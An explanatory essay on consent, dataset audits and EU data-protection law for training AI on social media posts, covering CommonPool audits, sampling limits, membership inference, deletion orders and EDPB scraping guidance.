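Professional guidance rarely requires researchers to get consent. The Association of Internet Researchers asks them to reconsider the ethics of a project at each stage, from its design to the destruction of the data, and leaves the decision to their judgement. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology, has authors state on a submission checklist whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose data they used, and whether an ethics board approved the collection. Authors can answer that consent was infeasible, but reviewers can challenge that answer.

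Of 203 papers, Goswami and colleagues counted 19 that raised privacy in connection with data collection and 12 that offered explicit methods of anonymisation. Both counts match the papers they list by name. The counts probably make practice look better than it is, because their searches included privacy terms, which would favour papers that mention the subject, and because they criticise several of the 12 for not explaining their anonymisation clearly enough.

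Older research on mental health had a slightly better record. *Researching Mental Health Disorders in the Era of Social Media* (Wongkoblap, Vadillo and Curcin, 2017) reviewed 48 studies that predicted mental health from social media. Eight reported informed consent, nine reported ethics board approval, and six reported anonymising their data. Several of the studies with consent recruited people through questionnaires or Facebook apps, which required users to agree before sharing anything. Many researchers collected public posts from Twitter, which let them do so without asking users.

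## Auditing datasets

A dataset audit systematically checks what a dataset contains, where it came from and what permission covers its use. It can find things the makers left out or never knew, whereas counting papers that mention consent shows only what researchers chose to report. An auditor may also want to know whether a particular model was trained on the dataset, usually because a company won't say. These questions need different methods, and answering one reveals little about the others. For example, a properly licensed dataset can be full of phone numbers. Checking a dataset for names also won't show whether people have since deleted the posts in it.

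### Where the texts came from

Tracing provenance means following a dataset back through earlier collections to the site where people wrote the posts. *CNSocialDepress* (2025), a Chinese dataset for detecting depression risk, consists of relabelled posts from SWDD, an older dataset collected from the platform Weibo. The newer team removed personal details and locations a second time, and reported that it complied with the GDPR. To find out whether the Weibo users agreed, an auditor has to go back to the people who built SWDD. Each reuse adds another step between the dataset and the people who wrote the posts.

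Documentation is supposed to make the tracing easier. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they built it, how they collected the data and whether the people in it consented. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, which describes whose writing a language dataset contains and who labelled it.

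*TEDI* (2025) provides indicators an auditor can use to score such documentation. They cover whether the makers mention how they identified sensitive content, whether they verified it, and whether anyone carried out an independent ethics review or an audit. Because the indicators are based on what the documentation mentions, an auditor who relies on them alone has not checked the data itself.

A datasheet can disclose privacy risks without resolving them. The one for *DataComp-LM* (2024), a very large collection of web text for training language models, states that nobody had conducted a formal ethics review because the data was already public through Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. It also states that the collection may contain medical information or private correspondence that people uploaded without consent or in the belief that a site was private. The makers promised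 to try to let people request the exclusion of particular web addresses. This would help someone with a personal blog, but it is much less useful to someone whose comment shares an address with many other people's comments in a long thread.

### Searching for personal information

Auditors use two kinds of software to find personal information in millions of texts. Pattern searches look for strings with a fixed format, such as an email address or a sixteen-digit card number. Trained models label words as names of people or places, which have no fixed format. Both make many mistakes, so a careful auditor uses them to pick out candidates and then checks them by hand.

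Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from the web between 2014 and 2022. Its makers released a table of image addresses and captions, and a script that downloads the images and blurs the faces. People had downloaded CommonPool more than 2.2 million times. In April 2025, the auditors fetched a random 0.1% of it, 12.8 million items. They extracted any text inside the images, ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal information, on that text and the captions, and added keyword searches.

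Much of this work is manual, as in the search for CVs. The auditors found 3,770 candidates by keyword, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing templates, illegible images and obvious fakes left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted a CV only if a LinkedIn profile or news article shared at least three details with it, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. This left 168 CVs. Since the sample was a thousandth of the whole, they estimated that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 CVs they could have confirmed in this way, at 95% confidence. Some of the 168 listed a disability or a criminal record, and some gave the birth dates of the applicant's children.

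The researchers also tested CommonPool's face blurring. On 100,000 random images, they compared the face detector that CommonPool's makers had used with a commercial one from Amazon. Only Amazon's tool found a face in 1,445 images, and 854 of those showed a real person. At that rate, the full dataset has at least 100 million images with an unblurred face. Most of the missed faces were small, so many of these people would be hard to recognise from the picture alone.

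Hong and colleagues, whose team included members of a law school, argue that CommonPool remains subject to the GDPR because its incomplete blurring leaves people identifiable. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt information that people have made public themselves, but only if the company has a reasonable basis for thinking they did. The team argues that a company relying on an automated crawler never has that basis, because the crawler can't tell a person's own post from a leak. In their reading, the legal duties also apply to anyone who downloads the data. A company that trains on CommonPool could receive a deletion request and have no practical way to find that person among 12.8 billion items.

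A company could fairly argue that applicants put CVs online so that strangers will read their work history. That argument doesn't cover the children's birth dates or the referees' phone numbers, which belong to people who weren't looking for a job.

CommonPool contains images and captions, so the findings about faces don't apply to a dataset of posts. The search for names and numbers still applies, as does the finding that cleaning tools miss a great deal at this scale. I expect the same tools would find fewer names on Reddit because people write there under pseudonyms, which would make a Reddit dataset look safer than it is.

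### What a sample can show

Nobody can read every post in a large dataset, so the audit depends on a sample, and a clean sample proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose a dataset has 6.5 million tweets, about the size of the #ActuallyAutistic one. An auditor reads 3,000 chosen at random, looking for home addresses, and finds none. If a share *p* of all the tweets contained an address, the chance of drawing 3,000 without one would be:

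(1 − p)^3,000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the tweets contain an address, which is still up to 6,500 tweets.

If an auditor finds no addresses in a random sample, 3 divided by the number of posts read gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the share of posts that contain one. To lower that limit to 65 tweets in a dataset of 6.5 million, the auditor would have to read 300,000 posts and find no addresses, which takes 1,000 hours at 12 seconds each. These limits also assume that the reader misses nothing. After reading 3,000 posts, an auditor who overlooks one address in five could only rule out more than about 8,100 tweets with addresses.

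To find out whether people are identifiable, the auditor should draw authors at random and read everything each of them wrote, rather than sample individual posts, because one post may give a person's town and another their job. For the depression group in the dataset by Mankarious and colleagues, a sample of 300 people would mean reading about 71,000 texts. If none of the 300 were identifiable, up to 1% of the group, or about 65 people, still could be.

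### Reading the signs of refusal

To find out what permission covers a dataset, auditors look at the licence, at the terms of service of the sites it came from, and at robots.txt, a file in which a site tells crawlers what they may copy. (How much legal weight that file has depends on the country.)

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for a wide range of signs of refusal in the English part of CommonPool. They searched captions, text inside the images and the images' metadata for copyright notices, and estimated that about 122 million items carry one. Few items had notices in more than one of these places, so an auditor who checked only captions would have missed over 90% of the notices. Copyright notices and watermarks are rough evidence about consent to training, since a photographer may add one only to get credit.

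Watermarks were harder to detect. The team checked a random sample of 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 106, which puts the true share at 9% to 13%. Four detection models did well on a standard test in which half the images had a watermark. On the real images, the best model's F1 score was only 0.55, partly because the models tended to mistake any text in a picture for a watermark. Depression classifiers also do worse outside balanced tests.

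Two people then read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. For many of the rest, the terms were uninformative because the images were stored on services such as Amazon's and the dataset didn't record the pages where they had appeared.

Many sites now use robots.txt to block AI crawlers in particular. Among images from sites whose file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that banned it entirely. Only 3.9% of images came from sites with a blanket ban on all crawlers not named in the file. CommonPool's download script doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so most of the bans don't apply to it. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, but many sites blocked it only after it had archived their pages, and everyone who downloads CommonPool fetches the images directly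 from those sites.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers who audit training data, has measured how fast such refusals are spreading in text data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Between 2023 and 2024, restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The collection dates from 2019, so people who trained on it earlier had already copied what these sites now withhold. Longpre et al. point out that the restrictions, if developers respect them, will also shut out academics and non-commercial projects.

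For social media posts, signals such as robots.txt are seriously flawed because they come from the platform rather than the author. Reddit has blocked most crawlers while selling access to its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, so its robots.txt file reflects its business interests and is very weak evidence of whether a post's author objects to training. Authors can send their own signals by, for example, deleting a post, making their account private or writing "no AI training" in their profile. An auditor can check the first two by looking the posts up again, as Ruiz and colleagues did for their TikTok dataset. Few scraped datasets keep profile text, so the third is usually lost.

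### Testing whether a model learned from a dataset

When a developer won't disclose its training data, an auditor can test the model with membership inference, which checks whether a text is unusually easy for the model to predict. This barely works for single posts in a large general model. For the biggest model that Hayes and colleagues tested, a training text scored higher on such a test than an unseen one only 55% of the time.

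A weak signal adds up over a whole dataset, though. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 posts from the suspect dataset and pairs each with a similar post that cannot have been in the training data. If the model was not trained on the dataset, the suspect post should look more familiar to it in about 500 pairs. If it was, and the test is as weak as the one above, the count should be about 550. A count that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand audits.

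A fair comparison is hard to find. If the unseen posts are newer, the model may perform worse on them simply because people have started writing about other things. A positive result shows that the model learned from the dataset's posts, but not how the developer obtained them. A Reddit thread about insomnia could have come from a general web archive, a licence from Reddit or the depression dataset. To identify the source, the auditor needs text that exists only in the dataset. Before releasing it, the dataset's makers could add a few dozen invented posts with phrases that appear nowhere else.

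### Audits of social media datasets

Most checks on social media datasets have been reviews of what researchers wrote about them. Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, read 129 papers from 2013 to 2022 that predicted mental illness from social media. They recorded whether each paper mentioned any of 13 ethical practices, without judging how well the researchers had handled it.

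| Practice | Papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Rules for including people in the dataset | 96% |
| An ethics board | 39% |
| Removing identifying details from the data | 33% |
| Consent, or a reason for not seeking it | 24% |
| How the researchers store the data | 9% |
| Any plan to inform the people studied | 8% |

Researchers reported the details another team would need to repeat the experiment, but mostly left out what the people in the dataset might want to know. The average paper mentioned 5.3 of the 13 practices in 2013 and 6.8 in 2021 and 2022.

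The review also shows how weak practices pass from one team to the next. In 36% of the papers, researchers used a dataset that someone else had collected, and many named it without saying how they stored or shared their copy. Several papers between 2015 and 2022 repeated the argument that asking social media users for consent might coerce them. Ajmani and colleagues found no support for this. The argument is odd, since asking permission normally protects people from coercion.

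Some ethics statements would fail an audit on a first reading. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), a study of Reddit comments, states that users "consent to have their data made available to third parties" when they sign up, but accepting a platform's terms is not consent under the GDPR. *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese mental health dataset, is more honest about consent. It states that consent was not sought from the Weibo users because the dataset uses only public posts, so readers can judge that reason for themselves.

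*The Community Archive* (2026), which introduces an X dataset described as ethically sourced, compares the widely used X datasets. Most lacked either the text of the posts or details such as likes and follower links, and researchers had collected the rest without users' consent. The new dataset's creators stand to gain from finding fault with the alternatives, but the finding fits what Ajmani and colleagues saw.

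*From Languages to Geographies* (2024) examined hate-speech datasets for cultural bias, meaning whose idea of hatefulness the labels reflect. A privacy audit would have to consider the people attacked in the posts as well as the people who wrote them. Abusive posts often name their target, sometimes with a workplace or a street, and that person never agreed to have the post preserved.

### What audits miss

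Auditors can examine only the data they can access, and companies often don't disclose what they trained their models on. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool, which was meant for research but has a licence that permits commercial use. Privacy protections can also keep auditors out. *MATCHA* releases only summary statistics and derived features, and only to approved people. This protects the people who wrote the posts, but it means outsiders can't check whether the team removed identifying details properly. An auditor could check this by working inside the team's secure system and taking away only counts.

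A search for identifiers also misses traits that a post implies. Presidio would find nothing in "Week three on the new tablets and still wide awake at four every morning", or in the comment about a hook turn from which GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne. An auditor could ask a language model to guess each author's town, age and health and see how often it succeeds. This is probably the most realistic test of a pseudonymous dataset, but it leaves the auditor with a file of guesses about everyone in the dataset. The CommonPool auditors faced a smaller version of this problem. They kept their findings on a secure server, and they reworded the examples they published and added false details so that nobody could trace them.

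The third gap is that deleted posts can survive in archived copies. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with ADHD manage their time, used a Reddit archive that anyone can download by torrent. The researchers left out posts that people had deleted before the archive copied them. Posts deleted afterwards stay in the archive, as *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) acknowledges. Arctic Shift, a successor to the Pushshift archive, leaves out posts whose authors have filed a removal request, according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), but people can only file one if they know that Arctic Shift exists.

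*What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers and AI companions, shows how an audit of one release can mislead. The researchers are publishing post IDs but not the text or their labels, because a labelled set would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. An auditor would be right to approve this release, but the posts are still in Arctic Shift, which redistributes them without a licence.

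*Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 English-language datasets published between 2019 and 2024. Anyone can download 16 of them, 15 require a signed agreement, and 11 are available from their makers on request. The reviewers could not determine the availability of the other 17.

### After an audit finds a problem

Dataset makers usually respond to a bad finding by withdrawing the dataset or repairing it. LAION-5B is an earlier collection of five billion images and captions that overlaps heavily with CommonPool. Its makers withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without the links to that material in August 2024. By then companies had trained well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of the original.

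Withdrawal works less well for ordinary privacy complaints. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Some images become unavailable without a request, as sites close or block downloads. When Hong and colleagues fetched their sample, 21% of the image links no longer worked. The captions were still in the table, though, and people who had downloaded the images earlier still had them.

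People also go on using datasets after their makers withdraw them. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021) that researchers were still using it through copies and derived datasets. Similarly, after a dataset of a million Bluesky posts was withdrawn, several larger ones soon appeared. Makers who require registration at least have a list of people they can ask to delete their copies, while those who post an open download don't know whom to contact.

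American regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms that came from it. A quiz app had told users that it would not collect identifying information, then collected it, along with data about their friends, to predict people's personalities for political campaigns. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt the year before the order.

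In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. The company had misled customers about when it used face recognition, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built with data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

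A deletion order of this kind removes the benefit of breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. It is practical for a classifier that one company keeps on its own servers, but much less effective for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators would probably also hesitate to order the destruction of a general model that hundreds of millions of people use.

These three cases also depended on how a company had treated people who used its own product. A team that scrapes Reddit for posts about depression has usually told the people who wrote them nothing, so the FTC has no broken promise to cite. It would have to argue that the scraping itself was unfair, which is a harder case to make.

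## What data-protection law requires

The FTC's deletion orders punished companies that had misled their own customers. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data, whether or not it has misled anyone. That includes copying and labelling posts and training a model on them. The GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in it, so an American start-up that scores French users' posts has to comply, at least in principle.

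A developer has to work out whether it is handling personal data, which lawful basis it can use, whether any of the data are sensitive, whom it must inform, and what to do if people object. Whoever runs the finished model has to answer the same questions for the people it monitors.

### Posts, datasets and models as personal data

Pseudonymous posts are often personal data, because AI agents can now identify some authors cheaply. Replacing usernames with codes may not change this. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency. The agency replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the commenters that it would. The Court held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses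 it. The coded comments could be personal data for the agency, which had the key, but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify anyone. The agency still had to tell the commenters which organisations would receive what they had sent, because that duty depended on what the agency itself knew when it collected the comments.

A start-up that buys a coded dataset of Reddit posts is in a different position from Deloitte. Nobody could look up the bank's comments online, but searching for an unusual sentence from Reddit may lead to the account that posted it. A dataset that keeps posts word for word is therefore personal data for almost anyone who holds it, while a count of how many posts mention insomnia normally isn't.

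In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI*, a summary by the compliance-software company Secure Privacy, the guidelines set three criteria: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. An organisation can treat data that meet all three as anonymous, and otherwise has to analyse the risk of re-identification more closely. The dataset by Mankarious and colleagues fails the first criterion because it groups a couple of hundred texts under each user's number.

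It is harder to say whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models don't store any. The EDPB disagreed with that as a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in the training set, by attacking the model or by querying it, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and they can take resistance to membership inference into account. A large general model trained on deduplicated text might well meet this standard for most authors. A depression classifier fine-tuned on posts from a few thousand people is much less likely to meet it, since Hughes and colleagues could often tell which ambiguous posts such a classifier had learned from. If it doesn't, everyone who downloads the classifier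 holds health data about people in its training set.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. A clinic that buys a model containing personal data should make appropriate checks on how the developer obtained that data. According to the opinion, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself if it is anonymous, but it still applies when the clinic enters a new post, because the clinic is then processing the monitored person's data.

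### Choosing a lawful basis

The GDPR has six lawful bases for processing personal data. Three of them (a contract with the person, a legal obligation and saving a life) rarely apply to training on strangers' posts. A public university may be able to rely on its public task of doing research. That leaves private companies with consent or legitimate interests.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* are the most detailed official advice on this choice. They are still a draft, adopted on 7 July 2026 and open to comments until 30 October. They cover only private organisations that scrape data from elsewhere, or buy scraped data, to train generative AI, so they don't apply to Meta's use of its own users' posts, a university's depression dataset or a police tool. They also don't apply to a company that trains a plain classifier, but that company has to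 follow the same articles of the GDPR, so the EDPB's reasoning is a good guide to how a regulator would treat it.

The EDPB thinks scrapers will most probably be unable to rely on consent, because they have no contact with the people whose data they copy. It adds that people do not agree to scraping by putting personal data on an open web page, even if the site has no robots.txt file. Under the GDPR, this defeats Ghosh and colleagues' claim that LiveJournal users gave "implicit consent".

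To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to meet three conditions. Suppose one company wants to train a chat assistant on the post about the new tablets and billions of others, while another wants to use the post to train a depression detector to sell to employers.

Each company needs an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real, so a vague hope that the data will be useful isn't enough. Making money can count, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors. The EDPB gives a chat assistant and fraud detection as examples that could qualify. Selling employers guesses about applicants' health could fail this requirement in countries where employers may not ask about health.

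The processing must also be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work as well. A company that could train on synthetic or donated posts should consider doing so. Bagdon and colleagues succeeded with posts written for their study, so a company building a similar emotion classifier would struggle to justify scraping. The chat assistant's developer has a better case, since nobody can commission billions of texts, but the EDPB would still expect it to narrow the collection instead of copying as much of the web as possible.

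Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB considers their control over that data, the risk that they will censor themselves because they feel watched, and the risk that a model will help identify people who meant to be anonymous, particularly if it can search the web. These interests weigh more when the data is more sensitive. Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour, but measures that the law already requires do not count.

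In one of the EDPB's examples, an organisation that collects voice recordings from the internet to build a voice generator, and takes no precautions, can't rely on legitimate interests. In another, an organisation generally can rely on them when it trains a text model only on content that people have manifestly made public, takes steps against memorisation, lets people exercise their rights and names its sources. The developers of the chat assistant and the depression detector could both take these precautions, but the depression detector would still be meant to tell employers something that applicants didn't disclose.

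### When users can expect scraping

People's reasonable expectations matter in the balancing, and the EDPB illustrates them with two platforms. Users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape what they upload to a platform that is open to everyone, doesn't prohibit scraping, and tells them that others may scrape their uploads. They can't reasonably expect this on a platform that blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests and states that it doesn't allow the use of its users' data to develop AI.

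Reddit blocks most crawlers, so scraping it is close to the second case. Bluesky, with its open stream of posts, is closer to the first. Yet the outcry over the Bluesky dataset suggests that users' real expectations can differ a lot from those the law lets a company assume. The same sentence about insomnia would also get more protection on Reddit than on Bluesky, although its author probably never looked at either site's robots.txt. In the EDPB's defence, a scraper can check a site's rules but has no practical way to find out what a million users expect.

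The platform's rules don't settle the question. The EDPB tells companies to consider whether a site is a social network or a discussion forum, whether a post had access restrictions, and whether its author was a child or a public figure. It also advises them to exclude anything visible only after logging in, which would rule out much of Facebook. It doubts that people can expect scraping for every purpose, so someone who knows that companies train chatbots on Reddit posts may not expect a company to sort Reddit's users by mental health.

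### Sensitive data in ordinary sentences

The GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which include political opinions and religious beliefs, unless a listed exception applies. These data are harder to locate in social media posts than in a hospital database with a column for diagnoses. People reveal their politics through a joke or their religion by mentioning what they did on a Friday, often without meaning to disclose anything.

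The Court of Justice has repeatedly treated such indirect disclosures as sensitive data. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's spouse or partner could count as processing data on sexual orientation, because readers could infer the official's orientation from the name. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even if the medicines needed no prescription and might have been for someone else. On this reasoning, a post about new tablets is arguably health data even before anyone labels it.

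In its 2023 ruling on Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that if an organisation collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The Court also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the organisation wanted it. An incorrect flag of "probable depression" is therefore still health data about the person flagged.

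Posts also contain sensitive details about third parties, such as a mention that a flatmate takes lithium, and software that searches for names wouldn't find them. A strict reading of these rulings would make almost any large collection of social media posts unlawful.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

The EDPB looks to an older case about search engines for a way to limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data. In *GC and Others* (2019), four people in France wanted Google to remove links to pages that touched on matters such as politics, religion and criminal proceedings. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applied to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google therefore had to act when someone asked, but didn't have to check the whole web in advance.

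The EDPB suggests that the same reasoning can help a developer who scrapes the web to train a generative model, if four conditions hold:

1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The developer processes sensitive data only incidentally, as a residue that gets past its precautions, and never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the material includes sensitive data, and so to keep them out.
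4. The developer does what it can to prevent the spread of sensitive data.

The fourth condition requires the developer to filter data before collecting it and to avoid sites that by their nature contain sensitive data. The developer must also delete any sensitive data it later finds, including when someone makes a plausible request. It must then test whether outsiders can extract sensitive data from the model, filter the model's output, and keep monitoring that output after release.

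The comparison with a search engine can be challenged because Google can remove a link in minutes, while the EDPB itself accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) criticises the EDPB for admitting such practical difficulties in its draft without always adjusting its demands. The draft can also be criticised from the opposite side, because the 2023 ruling treated an organisation's aims as irrelevant, while the EDPB's second condition depends on them. The EDPB describes the search-engine reasoning as relevant only in similar circumstances and not as a general exemption, so a developer who relies on it is taking a legal risk.

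### Models built to detect illness or opinion

A monitoring model designed to detect depression fails the second condition. A team that searches Reddit for "I was diagnosed with depression" selects posts because they are about health, and its labels record the diagnosis. The same applies to a classifier of political views. Even a developer of a general-purpose model could have trouble using r/depression, since a support forum by its nature contains health data and is therefore among the sites to avoid.

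An operator who prompts a general model still needs its own exception for the people it monitors, even if the model's developer satisfies all four conditions. Asking the model whether a post shows depression is a deliberate attempt to produce health data about whoever wrote it.

Explicit consent is the most straightforward exception. A clinic may also be able to use the health care exception if the staff who handle the data are bound by professional secrecy. Teams that didn't ask for consent usually rely on one of two other exceptions.

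**Manifestly made public.** The GDPR lifts the prohibition on processing sensitive data when the person has manifestly made it public. The Court ruled in 2023 that this requires an informed choice to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. A candidate who tweets support for a party has clearly made that choice. So, arguably, has someone who writes "I have bipolar disorder" in an open forum, though if they use a pseudonym, their employer may not be able to tell who wrote it. The exception doesn't cover the post about the tablets, because its author never disclosed a depression diagnosis. Nor does it cover the couple of hundred other texts labelled on the basis of one disclosure, or data about the flatmate, who made nothing public. In a 2024 case that the campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the Court held that his public remark about being gay didn't permit Meta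 to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

Passing this test only lifts the prohibition. The organisation still needs a lawful basis, so a company that scores the political views of people who post openly about politics would also have to pass the balancing test.

The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, such as health information, also has an exception for scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and includes safeguards. The details vary by country. In Germany, for example, the researcher's interest must substantially outweigh that of the people concerned. The exception can justify a proper university study of how depressed people write, if it takes precautions such as pseudonymisation. It fits poorly once someone sells the classifier to screen applicants, because that isn't research. The GDPR also has looser rules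 on reusing existing data for research, so it is easier to bring data into a university project than to turn the results into a product.

A company that copies billions of posts and tries to discard the sensitive ones has a better legal position than a team that carefully selects 9,000 people with a diagnosis. This is odd, because the company's collection affects far more people, but it is defensible because the team's collection affects each person more.

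### Telling people and hearing their objections

An organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source normally has to tell them, typically within a month. It doesn't have to inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says organisations not engaged in research, archiving or statistics shouldn't routinely use this exemption.

In one of its examples, a developer collects social media pages and forum discussions going back 20 years, without names or other direct identifiers, from perhaps millions of people. A clear notice on the developer's website, along with other precautions, is enough. In another example, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and has to write to each of them.

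Reddit accounts have no names attached, but a team building a depression dataset could message a few thousand diagnosed users to notify them, just as it could to ask for consent. The team has to weigh that effort against the serious effect on people who never find out they were given a health label. A public notice probably wouldn't be enough for a recent dataset, but it might be for LiveJournal accounts that people abandoned years ago.

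A public notice must state the project's purpose and legal basis and identify the sources of the data as precisely as possible. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the pages scraped and the dates of collection. Reddit users who suspect their posts were collected could then look up an old thread, but the list wouldn't help the many people who have no reason to suspect anything.

When an organisation relies on legitimate interests, people can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The organisation must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB suggests going further by offering an opt-out list that people can join before scraping starts, without giving reasons.

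Pseudonymisation makes it harder for people to object to the use of their posts. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to collect extra information just to identify people, so a person may have to prove which posts are theirs. If the team kept no key linking its codes to people, objecting is as hard as withdrawing consent.

Monitored people have these rights as well, and often find them easier to use. Someone who suspects that an insurer has scored their posts can ask it for a copy of their data, including the score. The insurer must answer even if it bought the model from another company.

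### Police, employers and insurers

A police force in the EU that scans posts to prevent or investigate crime comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, which each member state has written into its own law. The police need a basis in national law, and consent can't replace it. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. In addition, the law must authorise the processing, someone's vital interests must be at stake, or the person must have manifestly made the data public. The directive also bans profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data. Intelligence agencies acting for national security are largely outside EU data-protection law.

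The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing them a job or a loan. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the customer relies heavily on it. A vendor whose "probable depression" flags an employer always follows would therefore be subject to this restriction, even if the employer signs the rejection letters. For decisions based on sensitive data, the vendor would need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

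The law also requires accuracy. The EDPB applies this requirement to a model's output as well as its training data, wherever the output is personal data. If only 7.5% of a model's flags are right, as in the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, an operator probably could not record each flag as a fact about a person without breaching the requirement.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. AI used for recruitment, for pricing life and health insurance, and for some police and immigration work is classed as high-risk and subject to duties such as testing and human oversight. The Act bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of their personality or traits. Its ban on recognising emotions at work and in schools covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, so it doesn't apply to software that detects sadness in employees'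 posts. Most of the high-risk duties aren't yet in force, because Parliament adopted a package in June 2026 that delays parts of the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the package's changes "more cosmetic than real".

### What courts and regulators have done

In the most important European ruling so far on training with social media posts, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025 to stop Meta from using public Facebook and Instagram posts. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia had sought the order in summary proceedings, and Meta began training four days after the ruling. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or change their settings. It recognised that the posts would include sensitive details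 about third parties but, drawing on *GC and Others*, held that the prohibition on processing such details would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove them.

The ruling helps developers of general models, but it rests on a preliminary assessment and doesn't bind courts in other countries. The flatmate's protection also now depends on her asking Meta to remove a post she may not know about. The ruling gives little help to anyone training a depression detector, because Meta wasn't trying to learn who was ill.

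Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, X and many other large companies for the whole EU, because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X suspended the training, and the case ended in September when X promised never to use the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok.

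The Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), issued on 4 December, concerns private messages. Several companies, which the statement doesn't name, had planned to train models on messages that AI agents could read after users connected their accounts. The regulator told them this would break the GDPR, partly because the other people in those conversations would know nothing about it, and the companies promised not to do it. Several also committed not to train on special category data. For public posts, the regulator reminds people that they can opt out, which leaves the burden on them.

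Regulators have been much harsher on monitoring. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites so that police could search them for faces. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after fines of €20 million each in Italy, Greece and France. Clearview argued that the Dutch authority had no power over it and called the decision unenforceable. The GDPR was clear enough in this case, but regulators have few ways of collecting a fine from a company with no office or customers in the EU.

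### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. A new exception would allow sensitive data that end up in training sets, which ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes as data "you never wanted but cannot fully avoid". The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data.

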